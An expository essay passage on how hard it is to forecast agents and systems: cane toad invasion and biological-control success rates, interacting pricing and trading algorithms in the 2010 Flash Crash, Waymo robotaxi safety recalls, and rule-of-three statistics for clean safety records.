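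The speed of the invasion also depended on local conditions. Urban and colleagues found that temperature, elevation, roads and other features of the environment accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in speed. They also noted that evolution alone should have accelerated every edge of the range, but the southern and inland edges slowed down. Toads in the Northern Territory, however, spread faster than conditions there would suggest. *Locomotor performance of cane toads differs between native-range and invasive populations* describes toads in Hawaii, where the Australian toads came from, as relatively sedentary. Watching them there would have given little warning of how their descendants would spread across Australia.

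Unlike Langton's ant, which always follows the same two rules, the toads changed over time. A forecaster who had studied the toads of 1935 perfectly would have needed to study them again in 2005. The general direction of the change was easier to predict than its size. In 2002, four years before the *Nature* paper on the toads, Travis and Dytham published simulations in which expanding populations evolved to travel further at their edges.

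### Forecasting the final range

Other forecasts concerned where the toads would stop. The usual method is to record the climates where a species lives, then look for the same climates on a map of the new country. Urban, Phillips and colleagues (2007), in *The cane toad's (Chaunus [Bufo] marinus) increasing ability to invade Australia*, noted that models based on the toad's native range implied that the invasion was nearly over. Their own model, based on where toads already lived in Australia, gave a potential range three times as large. Mongabay's *Cane toads to invade 2 million square kilometers of Australia* (2007) gives the new total in its headline.

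The toads have since settled in places hotter and seasonally much drier than their native range. They now occupy about a quarter of the continent, according to *Cane Toads on Cowpats*, or roughly 1.9 million square kilometres. That is close to the 2007 figure, but a model can predict the total area correctly and still be wrong about which places the toads will occupy.

The models disagree most about the south. In *Modelling species distributions without using species distributions*, Kearney, Phillips and colleagues predicted where the toad could live from its physiology rather than its known range. They timed toads hopping at five temperatures, then calculated how many hours a year would be warm enough for a toad to move about in each part of Australia, and where ponds would hold enough water for tadpoles. They concluded that in much of the far south, tadpoles could develop but adults would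 be too cold to hunt or breed. The 2007 model had marked large parts of that region as suitable. Kearney and colleagues attributed this to extrapolation, since the region combines conditions that no Australian toad had yet experienced.

Their model predicted that the north-western front would advance 60 to 65 kilometres a year, which fits well with the 30 to 78 that observers had recorded. This match supports the model less than it seems to, because they had set the toads' activity level using radio-tracked animals from around the front. Their predicted southern limit could also be wrong if toads can adapt to cold. *The thermal dependency of locomotor performance evolves rapidly within an invasive species* gives some reason to think they can, since it reports rapid evolution in how temperature affects movement. However, *No evidence for cold-adapted life-history traits in cool-climate populations*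 found no such adaptation in the traits it examined. Toads have meanwhile entered cold mountain country in the south-east.

### Harm that biologists overestimated

Once biologists understood how poisonous the toads were to Australian predators, some forecasts overestimated the harm. Forecasts of severe decline were right for the yellow-spotted monitor, a large lizard. According to *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist*, its numbers fell by more than 90 per cent where toads arrived, and it remains rare there. The lace monitor, a close relative, also suffers when toads first appear, but it is common in many places that toads colonised long ago.

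Shine and Phillips (2014), in *Unwelcome and unpredictable*, cite field research on tropical snakes that did not confirm laboratory predictions. They also cite two studies of freshwater crocodiles. One found that toads caused mass deaths, while the other found no such impact at Lake Argyle. Results from one site were therefore a poor guide to the toads' effect at another, even for the same predator species.

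Some predators learn to cope with toads. The common planigale, a tiny marsupial, quickly learns to avoid them, and so does at least one native frog. Water rats eat toads but leave the poisonous parts. An animal can learn only if its first toad doesn't kill it, so a forecast must account for the size of the dose as well as the strength of the poison. The harm toads did is also hard to measure, because nobody surveyed their effect on native wildlife until 1975 and animal numbers vary naturally from year to year.

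Shine and Phillips, who describe their own opinion as highly biased, call the overall record of predicting where the toads would go and what they would do there "abysmal". That judgment is too harsh if applied to everything people could have known in 1935, because people could have asked how often such releases work.

### How often biological control works

Biological control means using one living thing to suppress another. *An Alternative Perspective for the Theory of Biological Control* reports that 1,764 of 2,384 natural enemy species released against insects and other arthropods failed to control them, so only 26 per cent succeeded. Enemies released against weeds had a success rate of 38 per cent.

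Many species released to control pests fail to survive and breed in the new country. *Benefits and Risks of Native and Exotic Biological Control Agents* gives figures for 387 species introduced to Latin America. Of these, 128 (33 per cent) established themselves, and 57 (about 15 per cent of the total) went on to significantly reduce the target pest.

The success rate depends on whether one counts target pests or the enemies released against them. *Predicting natural enemy efficacy in biological control using ex-ante analyses* reports that people have released more than 2,000 enemy species worldwide against about 400 pests and weeds, and that 283 of those targets came under at least partial control. That is about 70 per cent of the targets, even though most of the enemies failed, because people tried about five enemies for each target.

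Such a rate can be fairly reliable even when the outcome of a single release is hard to predict. Whether an enemy succeeds depends on details such as when it hatches, which stage of the pest it attacks and what will eat it. Researchers have found little evidence that particular traits of an enemy consistently predict success, partly because they have too little data. The total across many releases is easier to predict. If each of 100 independent releases has a 26 per cent chance of working, the number of successes will usually fall between 17 and 35, and someone who predicts failure every time will be right about three times in four.

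The counts are an imperfect guide to the toad because they mostly concern insects, often specialists that attack one kind of pest, while the toad eats almost anything. The 26 per cent figure therefore probably overestimates the toad's chances. The same worldwide review lists only ten releases with negative outcomes, which would have been falsely reassuring about an animal so unlike the others.

Mungomery knew roughly what these figures would show, although nobody had them in 1935. In 1934, the year before he fetched the toads, he wrote that the path to success in biological control was "strewn with the remains of optimistic attempts", and warned that a false step could be disastrous.

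## Trading and pricing programs: simple rules reacting to one another

Pricing and trading programs can surprise people even when their rules stay the same. Each may follow a short rule, but the programs react to one another, and each program's author seldom knows the others' rules.

### Two booksellers

*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, by the biologist Michael Eisen, describes a small example from 2011. A researcher in his laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology, on Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

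Eisen watched the page and worked out what was happening. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. If bordeebook's price at the start of a round is B, its price at the end is

1.270589 × 0.9983 × B = 1.268429 × B.

Each round therefore raised the price by about 27 per cent. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93. If the book started at $50, which is only a guess, the price had to multiply by about 473,973. The number of rounds this takes is

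ln(473,973) / ln(1.268429) = 13.069 / 0.2378 ≈ 55.

At one round a day, that is about eight weeks.

Neither rule looks dangerous alone, because against a rival whose price is fixed, each changes its seller's price once and then leaves it there. If the rival charges $50, profnath's rule gives about $49.92, which makes its copy the cheapest by a few cents, and bordeebook's rule gives $63.53. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy to sell and planned to buy one from profnath if an order came in, so it needed a margin.

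If the product of the two factors is above 1, prices rise without limit, and if it is below 1, they sink towards zero. If both sellers used profnath's factor, the price would halve in about 204 rounds. A seller who knew only their own factor couldn't tell whether prices would rise or fall, however carefully they studied their own program.

Once Eisen had both factors, the prices became very easy to forecast. Early in the period he watched, bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57. Multiplying that eight times by 1.268429, the product of the two factors, gives about $23,698,700. This is $44 above the actual peak, and rounding in the published factors could explain the difference. But Eisen could not use the factors to predict when a person would step in. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed, to $134.97.

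### The selling program of 6 May 2010

The booksellers' spiral was harmless, since anyone could still buy a used copy. A year earlier, programs reacting to one another had disrupted the American stock market in what became known as the Flash Crash. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading shares dropped by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss and ended the day 348 points down.

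The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate American futures and share trading. The agencies took no view on its findings. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces most of the report's summary, which traces the crash to the market for the E-mini contract.

An E-mini is a contract used to bet on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Investors who own shares often sell E-minis to protect themselves against a fall in share prices. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion, using a program with a simple rule. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

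The program was widely used across markets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010). Barclays Capital supplied it, and the fund company, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed, chose the settings.

Tying sales to volume makes sense if heavy trading means that many people want to buy, but volume can also be high because the same contracts keep changing hands. Many of the program's first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very fast and rarely hold much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, while trading nearly 140,000 in all. Volume rose, so the program sold faster, even though other investors had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales.

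A simplified calculation shows how such a loop can work. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands five times within a minute, counting the first sale. Selling 1,000 contracts then adds 5,000 to the volume, and the program responds by selling 9% of that, or 450 more, in the next minute. Those lead to about 200 more, and the extra sales eventually total about 820. If each contract changed hands twelve times instead, 1,000 sales would lead to 1,080, then to 1,166, and sales would keep growing, as the book prices did. This growth happens when each contract changes hands more than about eleven times (1/0.09).

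The real market was more complicated, with thousands of other people trading, but resale did become intense. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

### Minute by minute

Investors were already nervous that day about Greek government debt, and many buyers had withdrawn before the program started. All times in the table are Eastern.

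| Time | What happened in the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:30 | Buy orders waiting in the market total $2.65 billion, down from nearly $6 billion that morning |
| 2:32 | The selling program starts |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts they had built up; the price falls about 3 per cent in four minutes |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders pass contracts back and forth; the price falls another 1.7 per cent and waiting buy orders shrink to about $58 million |
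| 2:45:28 | The exchange halts trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes; the price steadies and soon starts to rise |
| 2:51 | The selling program finishes, with prices rising rapidly |

In the four and a half minutes before the halt, the E-mini lost more than 5 per cent. Arbitrage traders spread the fall to ordinary shares by buying cheap E-minis and selling the shares or a fund that tracks the index.

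A second collapse began in individual shares just as the E-mini was recovering. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had set their programs to pause if prices moved too far, so that people could check whether the data were wrong. This is a sensible precaution for one firm, but many firms paused at the same time. Some of the people deciding whether to resume feared that a catastrophe had happened that they hadn't yet heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew completely.

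Other simple rules then produced extreme prices for some shares. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell if a share falls below a set price. Firms that were required to keep offering to buy and sell did so with "stub quotes", offers so far from the market price that nobody was supposed to accept them. Once the other buyers had gone, automatic sell orders were matched with stub quotes, and some shares sold for a penny. Others sold for $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level, and the exchanges later cancelled them. But over 98 per cent of the shares traded in those twenty minutes sold for within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price.

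### What people could have foreseen

The fund company had made a sale at least as large within the previous year. That time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, because the company combined manual trading with programs whose rules used price and time as well as volume. On 6 May the whole sale took twenty minutes. Besides the company's earlier sale, there had been only one other single-day sale of that size in the previous twelve months. That was too few to estimate the effect of such a sale, especially with these program settings and when traders were already nervous.

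Economists had already described this kind of crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, cites a 2008 model by Huang and Wang in which staying in the market all the time is costly, so firms that trade as middlemen keep their holdings small. A sudden excess of sell orders can then overwhelm these firms and crash the price without any bad news about the companies. The model showed that such a crash was possible, but predicting when it would happen takes much more information.

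Kirilenko and colleagues also tested whether the fast traders had behaved unusually. They had records of every completed E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 accounts. They picked out accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little, and classed the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders. They then measured how these traders' holdings moved with prices from second to second on the three ordinary days, and checked whether the relationship changed as prices crashed.

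The high-frequency traders' behaviour during the crash did not differ significantly from their behaviour on the three ordinary days. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. Even in normal trading, they tended to sell just before the price dropped. On the three ordinary days, they made about 34 per cent of the sales in which the seller accepted a waiting offer to buy, but 55 per cent of the last such sales before a fall in price.

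So a forecaster who had studied these programs from Monday to Wednesday would have described their behaviour on Thursday quite well and still missed the crash. The programs traded as they had before, but this time far more contracts were for sale than they would hold. However, the crash included only about 13 minutes of falling prices, and a test on so little data can miss a real change in behaviour. The slower middlemen did change how they traded.

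### The dispute over the cause

CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, objected to the staff report's emphasis on one seller. It noted that the fund company's 75,000 contracts made up 1.3 per cent of that day's E-mini volume, and less than 5 per cent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall (CME Group, 2010).

The 5 per cent figure is weaker evidence against the official account than it looks. The program set its sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume. If volume doubled from one minute to the next, those sales would be only 4.5 per cent of the new volume, so a program following its rule exactly would fall below 9 per cent during a surge.

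CME Group's stronger objection is that more than half of the sale took place while prices were rising. The staff's own figures support this, since the program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes up to 2:45 and the remaining 40,000 in the six minutes or so after the halt. Prices rose even though the program was selling more than twice as fast as it had during the fall. Its selling therefore can't explain the crash unless one also explains why buyers left and why they came back.

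CME Group has a stake in how the crash is explained, because the official account says it began in CME's market. In a separate account, CME Group argues that the futures market held up better than the stock market. At the height of the trouble, the range of E-mini prices was as little as a fifth of the range for the main fund tracking the same index. This fits the second collapse, in individual shares, but does not show what started the first.

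In April 2015, five years after the crash, the futures regulator, the CFTC (2015), charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in Britain, with manipulating the E-mini market and contributing to the conditions that led to the crash. It accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. E-mini traders can see the orders waiting near the current price, and a large volume of sell orders suggests that the price is about to fall.

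According to the CFTC's complaint (2015), Sarao's program typically placed four to six exceptionally large sell orders at once, each priced a step above the last. Treasury & Risk's *Trading Abuses Go Unpunished* (2015) reports that on 6 May his orders totalled about $200 million, between 20 and 29 per cent of all sell orders at the time. He replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them that afternoon.

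Sarao later admitted contributing to an extreme order imbalance on several days, including 6 May, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). The court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. His admission helps explain why the market was fragile, but not why it crashed on that day. The complaint lists twelve days on which his program allegedly distorted prices, and the Flash Crash happened on only one of them.

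The earlier investigations were unlikely to notice him. James Moser, the CFTC's acting chief economist at the time, told Treasury & Risk that investigators had the full record of orders but didn't look for spoofing because they weren't thinking about it. Kirilenko and colleagues used only completed trades, so they could not see cancelled orders. Their study is also not fully independent of the staff report, which drew on an early version of it.

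The explanations are compatible. Worried investors and Sarao's orders can account for the fragile market, and the fund company's program can account for the unusual amount of selling at 2:32. Resale among fast traders explains why the program sped up when it should have slowed down. It is harder to determine how much each contributed, because nobody can rerun that afternoon without Sarao or with a different selling rule, as anyone can rerun Langton's ant after changing one square.

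### Halts and circuit breakers

The rule that stopped the E-mini's fall was about as simple as the rules that had caused it. The exchange's software checks for chains of stop orders, in which each sale lowers the price enough to trigger the next. If such a chain would push the E-mini down more than 6 index points, about half a per cent, the software halts trading for five seconds. During the halt, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades go through. An auction then sets a new starting price.

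Prices started to recover as soon as trading resumed, which suggests that the halt worked, but we can't tell from a single event whether buyers were about to return anyway. The staff report concluded that a pause gives people time to reconsider and programs time to reset.

But the firms' own pauses had made matters worse in individual shares. When one firm pauses alone, its offers to buy disappear while other traders' orders to sell keep arriving, whereas a halt by the exchange makes the sellers wait too. A safety rule that works for one machine can fail when many machines follow it at once. Driverless taxis that share one queue for human help have the same problem.

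Market-wide circuit breakers, rules that stop trading after a large price move, already existed in 2010, but none halted trading on 6 May. Within weeks the SEC and the exchanges added a trial version for individual shares. If a share's price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, trading in it stopped across the country for the next five. The trial covered S&P 500 companies from June, and in September the SEC extended it to the Russell 1000, a broader index, and to some funds.

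A breaker of this kind pauses trading only after a price has moved, so a share with no buyers could still trade at a penny before the pause began. The SEC's staff therefore planned to consider "limit up/limit down" rules, which forbid trades outside a set price range but let trading continue inside it. A price limit would also have stopped the two booksellers' programs, which, as Eisen noted, had no check on whether a price was reasonable.

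Such rules don't require anyone to foresee which programs will interact or how. A regulator can predict that a share won't fall beyond a certain point without a pause in trading, though the sequence of trades remains as hard to predict as before. This prediction holds only in markets where the rule applies. In October 2014 a similar sudden disruption hit the market for US government bonds, which the 2010 trial had not covered. Kirilenko and colleagues suggested that such events may be part of a "new normal".

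## Driverless taxis: situations the designers did not list

A stock exchange can stop all trading for five seconds while traders and their programs catch up, but nobody can pause a city street. A driverless car has to cope with whatever it meets there, including situations its designers never considered. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 metropolitan areas. Its cars had trouble with several such situations between September 2025 and November 2026.

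These cases are unusually well documented because Waymo must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. Each report starts a recall, which for Waymo usually means a software update, and describes what went wrong and how the company has fixed it or plans to. Each fix is in effect a prediction that the problem will stop, and later events show whether it did.

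Driverless taxis crash less often than people do on the roads where researchers have compared them. But most people with a driving licence would have coped with the situations below. These situations are therefore some evidence that an agent can surprise people who could have done the same task better themselves.

### Dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a junction with dead lights as a four-way stop, where everyone halts and then takes turns. Occasionally a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that its choice is safe.

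The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But so many cars sent confirmation requests at about the same time that a backlog formed. Some stopped in junctions and traffic lanes while they waited, adding to the jams. Waymo suspended the service, had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

To see how such a backlog grows, suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every 100 minutes on average. That makes an average of ten requests a minute, and the staff can answer 40 a minute, so hardly any car waits. If the requests are independent, more than 40 will arrive in the same minute less than once in a million years.

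If a blackout then raises the number of requests to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute and reaches 600 cars after half an hour. A car that joins at that point will wait 15 minutes, because the staff answer 40 requests a minute. Even if requests immediately drop back to ten a minute, clearing the backlog will take another 20 minutes. This calculation ignores that waiting cars send no new requests, which slows the queue's growth, and that they block other cars, which may then need help.

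The average of ten requests a minute was correct, and the staff could handle four times that rate. The forecast failed because it treated the requests as independent, when the blackout caused hundreds of cars to send requests at once.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. Its fix was to send the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out.

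Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, considered the conditions unusual but foreseeable. He and Matt Wansley had called for emergency plans that allow for overwhelmed remote assistants and for driverless cars obstructing roads. Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor handling of the queue might have made the delays worse than a staff shortage alone would have. Some stopped taxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff helped them could matter. The designers had anticipated dark traffic lights, but their plan did not allow for thousands of them producing requests on the same afternoon.

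### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars had a rule for this, and another against holding up "priority vehicles", which include buses.

The two rules caused no known trouble together until Waymo changed a third part of the software. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The software then sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo gave this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Turing's driver at the faulty traffic light had much the same problem, since stopping seemed safest but might cause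 another difficulty.

The first known case was on 22 September, about a week after the release became widespread, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then drove past the stop arm. In October Waymo's engineers noticed that such events had become more common and traced the cause. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

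The engineers changed the software so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over keeping out of its way. The new version passed Waymo's validation, and the company installed it on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. In December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles that already had the fix.

The incidents continued. The National Transportation Safety Board says it is investigating incidents in Austin, Texas, including one on 12 January 2026 and another two days later. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a repair was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the violations NHTSA had identified came after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo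 replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

The forecast that the fix would end the problem was wrong, but it is harder to tell how wrong. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, and almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Suppose NHTSA collected reports throughout that time, for two months before the fix and twelve after it. If violations had continued at the old monthly rate, about 86 per cent of them would have come after the fix. If the fix had cut the rate by two-thirds, about 67 per cent still would have. NHTSA's statement that most came after the fix is consistent with both cases, so it doesn't show how much the fix helped. The actual share might, but NHTSA's filing marks the total as confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted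 Came After the*, 2026).

Waymo's reply is also hard to evaluate, because a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited and schools close for much of the summer. But Austin's school district had been watching closely enough to document 19 violations, so several months without a citation is at least mildly encouraging. NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents. The cause may be different from the one Waymo repaired.

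### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in 2025. Its cars should stay out of lanes closed for construction, but a closure can take many forms, and crews may set one up overnight. Waymo described 13 cases of its cars entering construction zones, all in April and May, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn figures in the table come from Waymo's next freeway recall, which Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

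| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones; Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how the cars learn of closures and respond to them |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes; Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software, and freeway driving resumes from 25 June |
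| 1 October–6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more incidents |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from all its freeways |

The April and May incidents had different causes, though they looked alike from the roadside. In Phoenix the cars failed to recognise the signs on the ramps. In the Bay Area some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, while the software in others gave too much weight to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway. In that second group, as at the school buses, a sensible rule overrode a more important one. Elliot Slade, a passenger in May, recalled construction signs, lights and police in the distance and said his taxi sped up, CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

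The June update dealt with both causes. It helped the cars recognize construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had driven into a closure. These were reasonable repairs to the faults the company had found, but its cars had entered closed lanes eight more times by early November, and three further incidents followed on 9 November.

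The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, then called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". It cited three taxis that had driven into an active closure near Burlingame, and noted that the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective work. Waymo also stopped its freeway service in other states. On 19 November it filed a recall covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, but had not yet finished the permanent remedy. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents.

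The ban's effect is easy to predict, because a car that never uses a freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane. Like a price limit on a stock exchange, the ban works without anyone having to list what could go wrong. But the taxis can no longer make the trips that Waymo put them on freeways to make.

### An officer out of sight

Waymo filed a second recall the same day, concerning junctions where a person directs traffic. Its cars were supposed to follow hand signals from police and other emergency workers. On 8 May 2026 an officer signalled one of them to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer from its sensors, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

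When the officer disappeared from view, the car behaved as though the order to stop had lapsed. A human driver would assume that the officer was still there and that the order still applied, which nobody would think to put in a driving manual. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms the outline of the incident, though not every detail.

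Waymo began rolling out a software update in mid-September and finished on 6 November. Nobody has yet published enough data on the update to judge whether it fixes the problem.

A Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco had a similar problem with police in early November. California's highway patrol sometimes creates a "traffic break" by weaving slowly across every lane with lights flashing, which holds traffic back while workers clear debris or deal with a crash. The Waymo tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that his first traffic break confused him too. He had no rule for it either, but he guessed that he shouldn't pass a police car swerving with its lights on, and stayed behind it.

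Hogan's explanation is that driving is partly a social activity. Drivers wave one another through, read faces and improvise an order of turns when the lights fail. He also asks what a car should do if the person directing traffic isn't a police officer, or if a police diversion leads onto a freeway that the car may not use. These questions have fairly obvious answers, but a designer has to think of the questions first.

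### Why the list never ends

Waymo had other, equally varied problems during the same period. On faster roads, a car that detected a flooded lane might slow down but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Crowds at the Fourth of July fireworks in San Francisco disrupted the service. Smith mentions a car that failed to detect a stowaway in its boot. According to NHTSA, in January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. A careful human driver might have hit the child too, so this case is weaker evidence of a gap in the software.

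Each of these situations is rare, but there are so many kinds that a car will often meet one. If there are 10,000 kinds, and each comes up on average once in ten million miles, a car will meet one about every 1,000 miles.

Testing uncovers unlisted situations slowly. The chance that a particular kind has still not come up after ten million miles is e⁻¹, or about 37 per cent, so about 3,700 of the 10,000 kinds would remain unseen. About 2,300 of those would turn up for the first time over the next ten million miles. A forecaster with these figures could estimate how many new kinds of trouble to expect next year, but not what any of them would be.

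The real list is harder to deal with than this, because some situations are far rarer than others and new ones keep appearing. But a car doesn't need a separate rule for each situation, since general caution, such as slowing for anything unfamiliar, will get it through most of them. Caution can also cause trouble, as it did when hundreds of cars stopped to request help during the blackout.

### The crash rate

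Although these episodes kept surprising Waymo, its crash rate stayed fairly steady. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues counted crashes involving driverless Waymos up to January 2025 and compared them with estimates for human drivers in the same cities and on similar roads.

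The Waymos had about 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where injury crashes were 96 per cent rarer, with a margin of error from 87 to 99 per cent. The Waymos did not do significantly worse than people in any of the researchers' 11 crash types.

An earlier comparison by much the same team, after 7.1 million miles, had also found about 80 per cent fewer injury crashes. Using that figure to forecast the next 50 million miles would have given a very close result, but no indication of which cars would crash or how. More recent figures point the same way but have not been through the same review. Rivers reports that Waymo claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the crash rate per million miles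 is falling, based on the newspaper's own analysis of federal data. Accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles still tripled in 2025 because many more of them were on the road.

The comparison warrants some caution. Waymo employees made it, although they took the crashes from reports that the company must file with NHTSA. People don't report many of their minor crashes, so the team adjusted the human rate upwards, and the size of the gap depends partly on that adjustment. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of driverless cars, has argued that it takes far more driving to show a reduction in deaths than in injuries. None of these objections seems large enough to explain away a difference of four-fifths in injury crashes, but Koopman's means that we can't assume the same reduction in deaths.

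A more basic limit is that a crash rate counts only crashes. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the autumn's closed lanes, and the blackout mainly caused congestion. Of the four episodes, only the one with the hidden officer is known to have included a crash. The crash rate could stay low even if cars illegally passed school buses every week. A city that wants to forecast such violations has to count them separately.

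### What a clean record can prove

Counting works well for frequent events. For rarer and more serious ones, such as deaths, a tester may have only a record in which none has happened yet.

Suppose a car has passed 300 stopped school buses correctly. Its chance of failing at each one may still not be zero. If that chance is p and each bus is an independent trial, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record, set this probability to 5 per cent:

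(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a car handles 300 stopped buses without a failure, the tester can be fairly confident that its failure rate is below 3/300, or 1 per cent. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the car failed at more than 1 per cent of buses, a run of 300 successes would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. But with a failure rate just below 1 per cent, a fleet that meets 10,000 stopped buses a month could still pass up to 100 of them illegally.

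Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the same reasoning to deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as a trial, a driverless fleet would need to drive

n ≈ 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate was no higher than the human one. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. If one death occurred along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are moderately better than people, rather than no worse, takes billions.

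Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver by December 2025. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving its cars, the rule of three would have put the upper limit on their death rate at 3 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. A clean record of that length could not on its own have ruled out a rate that high, although the large fall in injury crashes makes it much less likely.

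The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, which is doubtful for a fleet that shares one set of software. The 13 freeway entries in April and May fell on three days, seven of them on 18 May. If one Waymo misreads a row of cones, the next is likely to make the same mistake, whereas a second human driver would probably read the cones correctly. A million miles driven by identical cars past the same few places therefore provide less information than the rule of three assumes, and an unfamiliar layout can cause several failures before anyone notices the first.

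### New software and new cities

The failure rate p also has to stay the same from the first trial to the last, but every software release could change it. The school-bus fault shows that a small change can be enough. The rule against obstructing buses had been in the cars for some time and began to cause trouble only when Waymo changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. However many buses the cars had passed correctly before September 2025, those successes were evidence about the older software.

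Read strictly, this would mean restarting the count with each release. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would need about 20 months on unchanged software to cover RAND's 275 million miles, and Waymo updates its cars far more often than that. In practice nobody discards the old record, because most of the software stays the same between releases and engineers can run a new version in simulation on situations that earlier cars recorded. Much of the evidence therefore carries over, but engineers have to judge how much, because they can't calculate it from the mileage. Waymo's school-bus fix also passed its validation, but violations continued.

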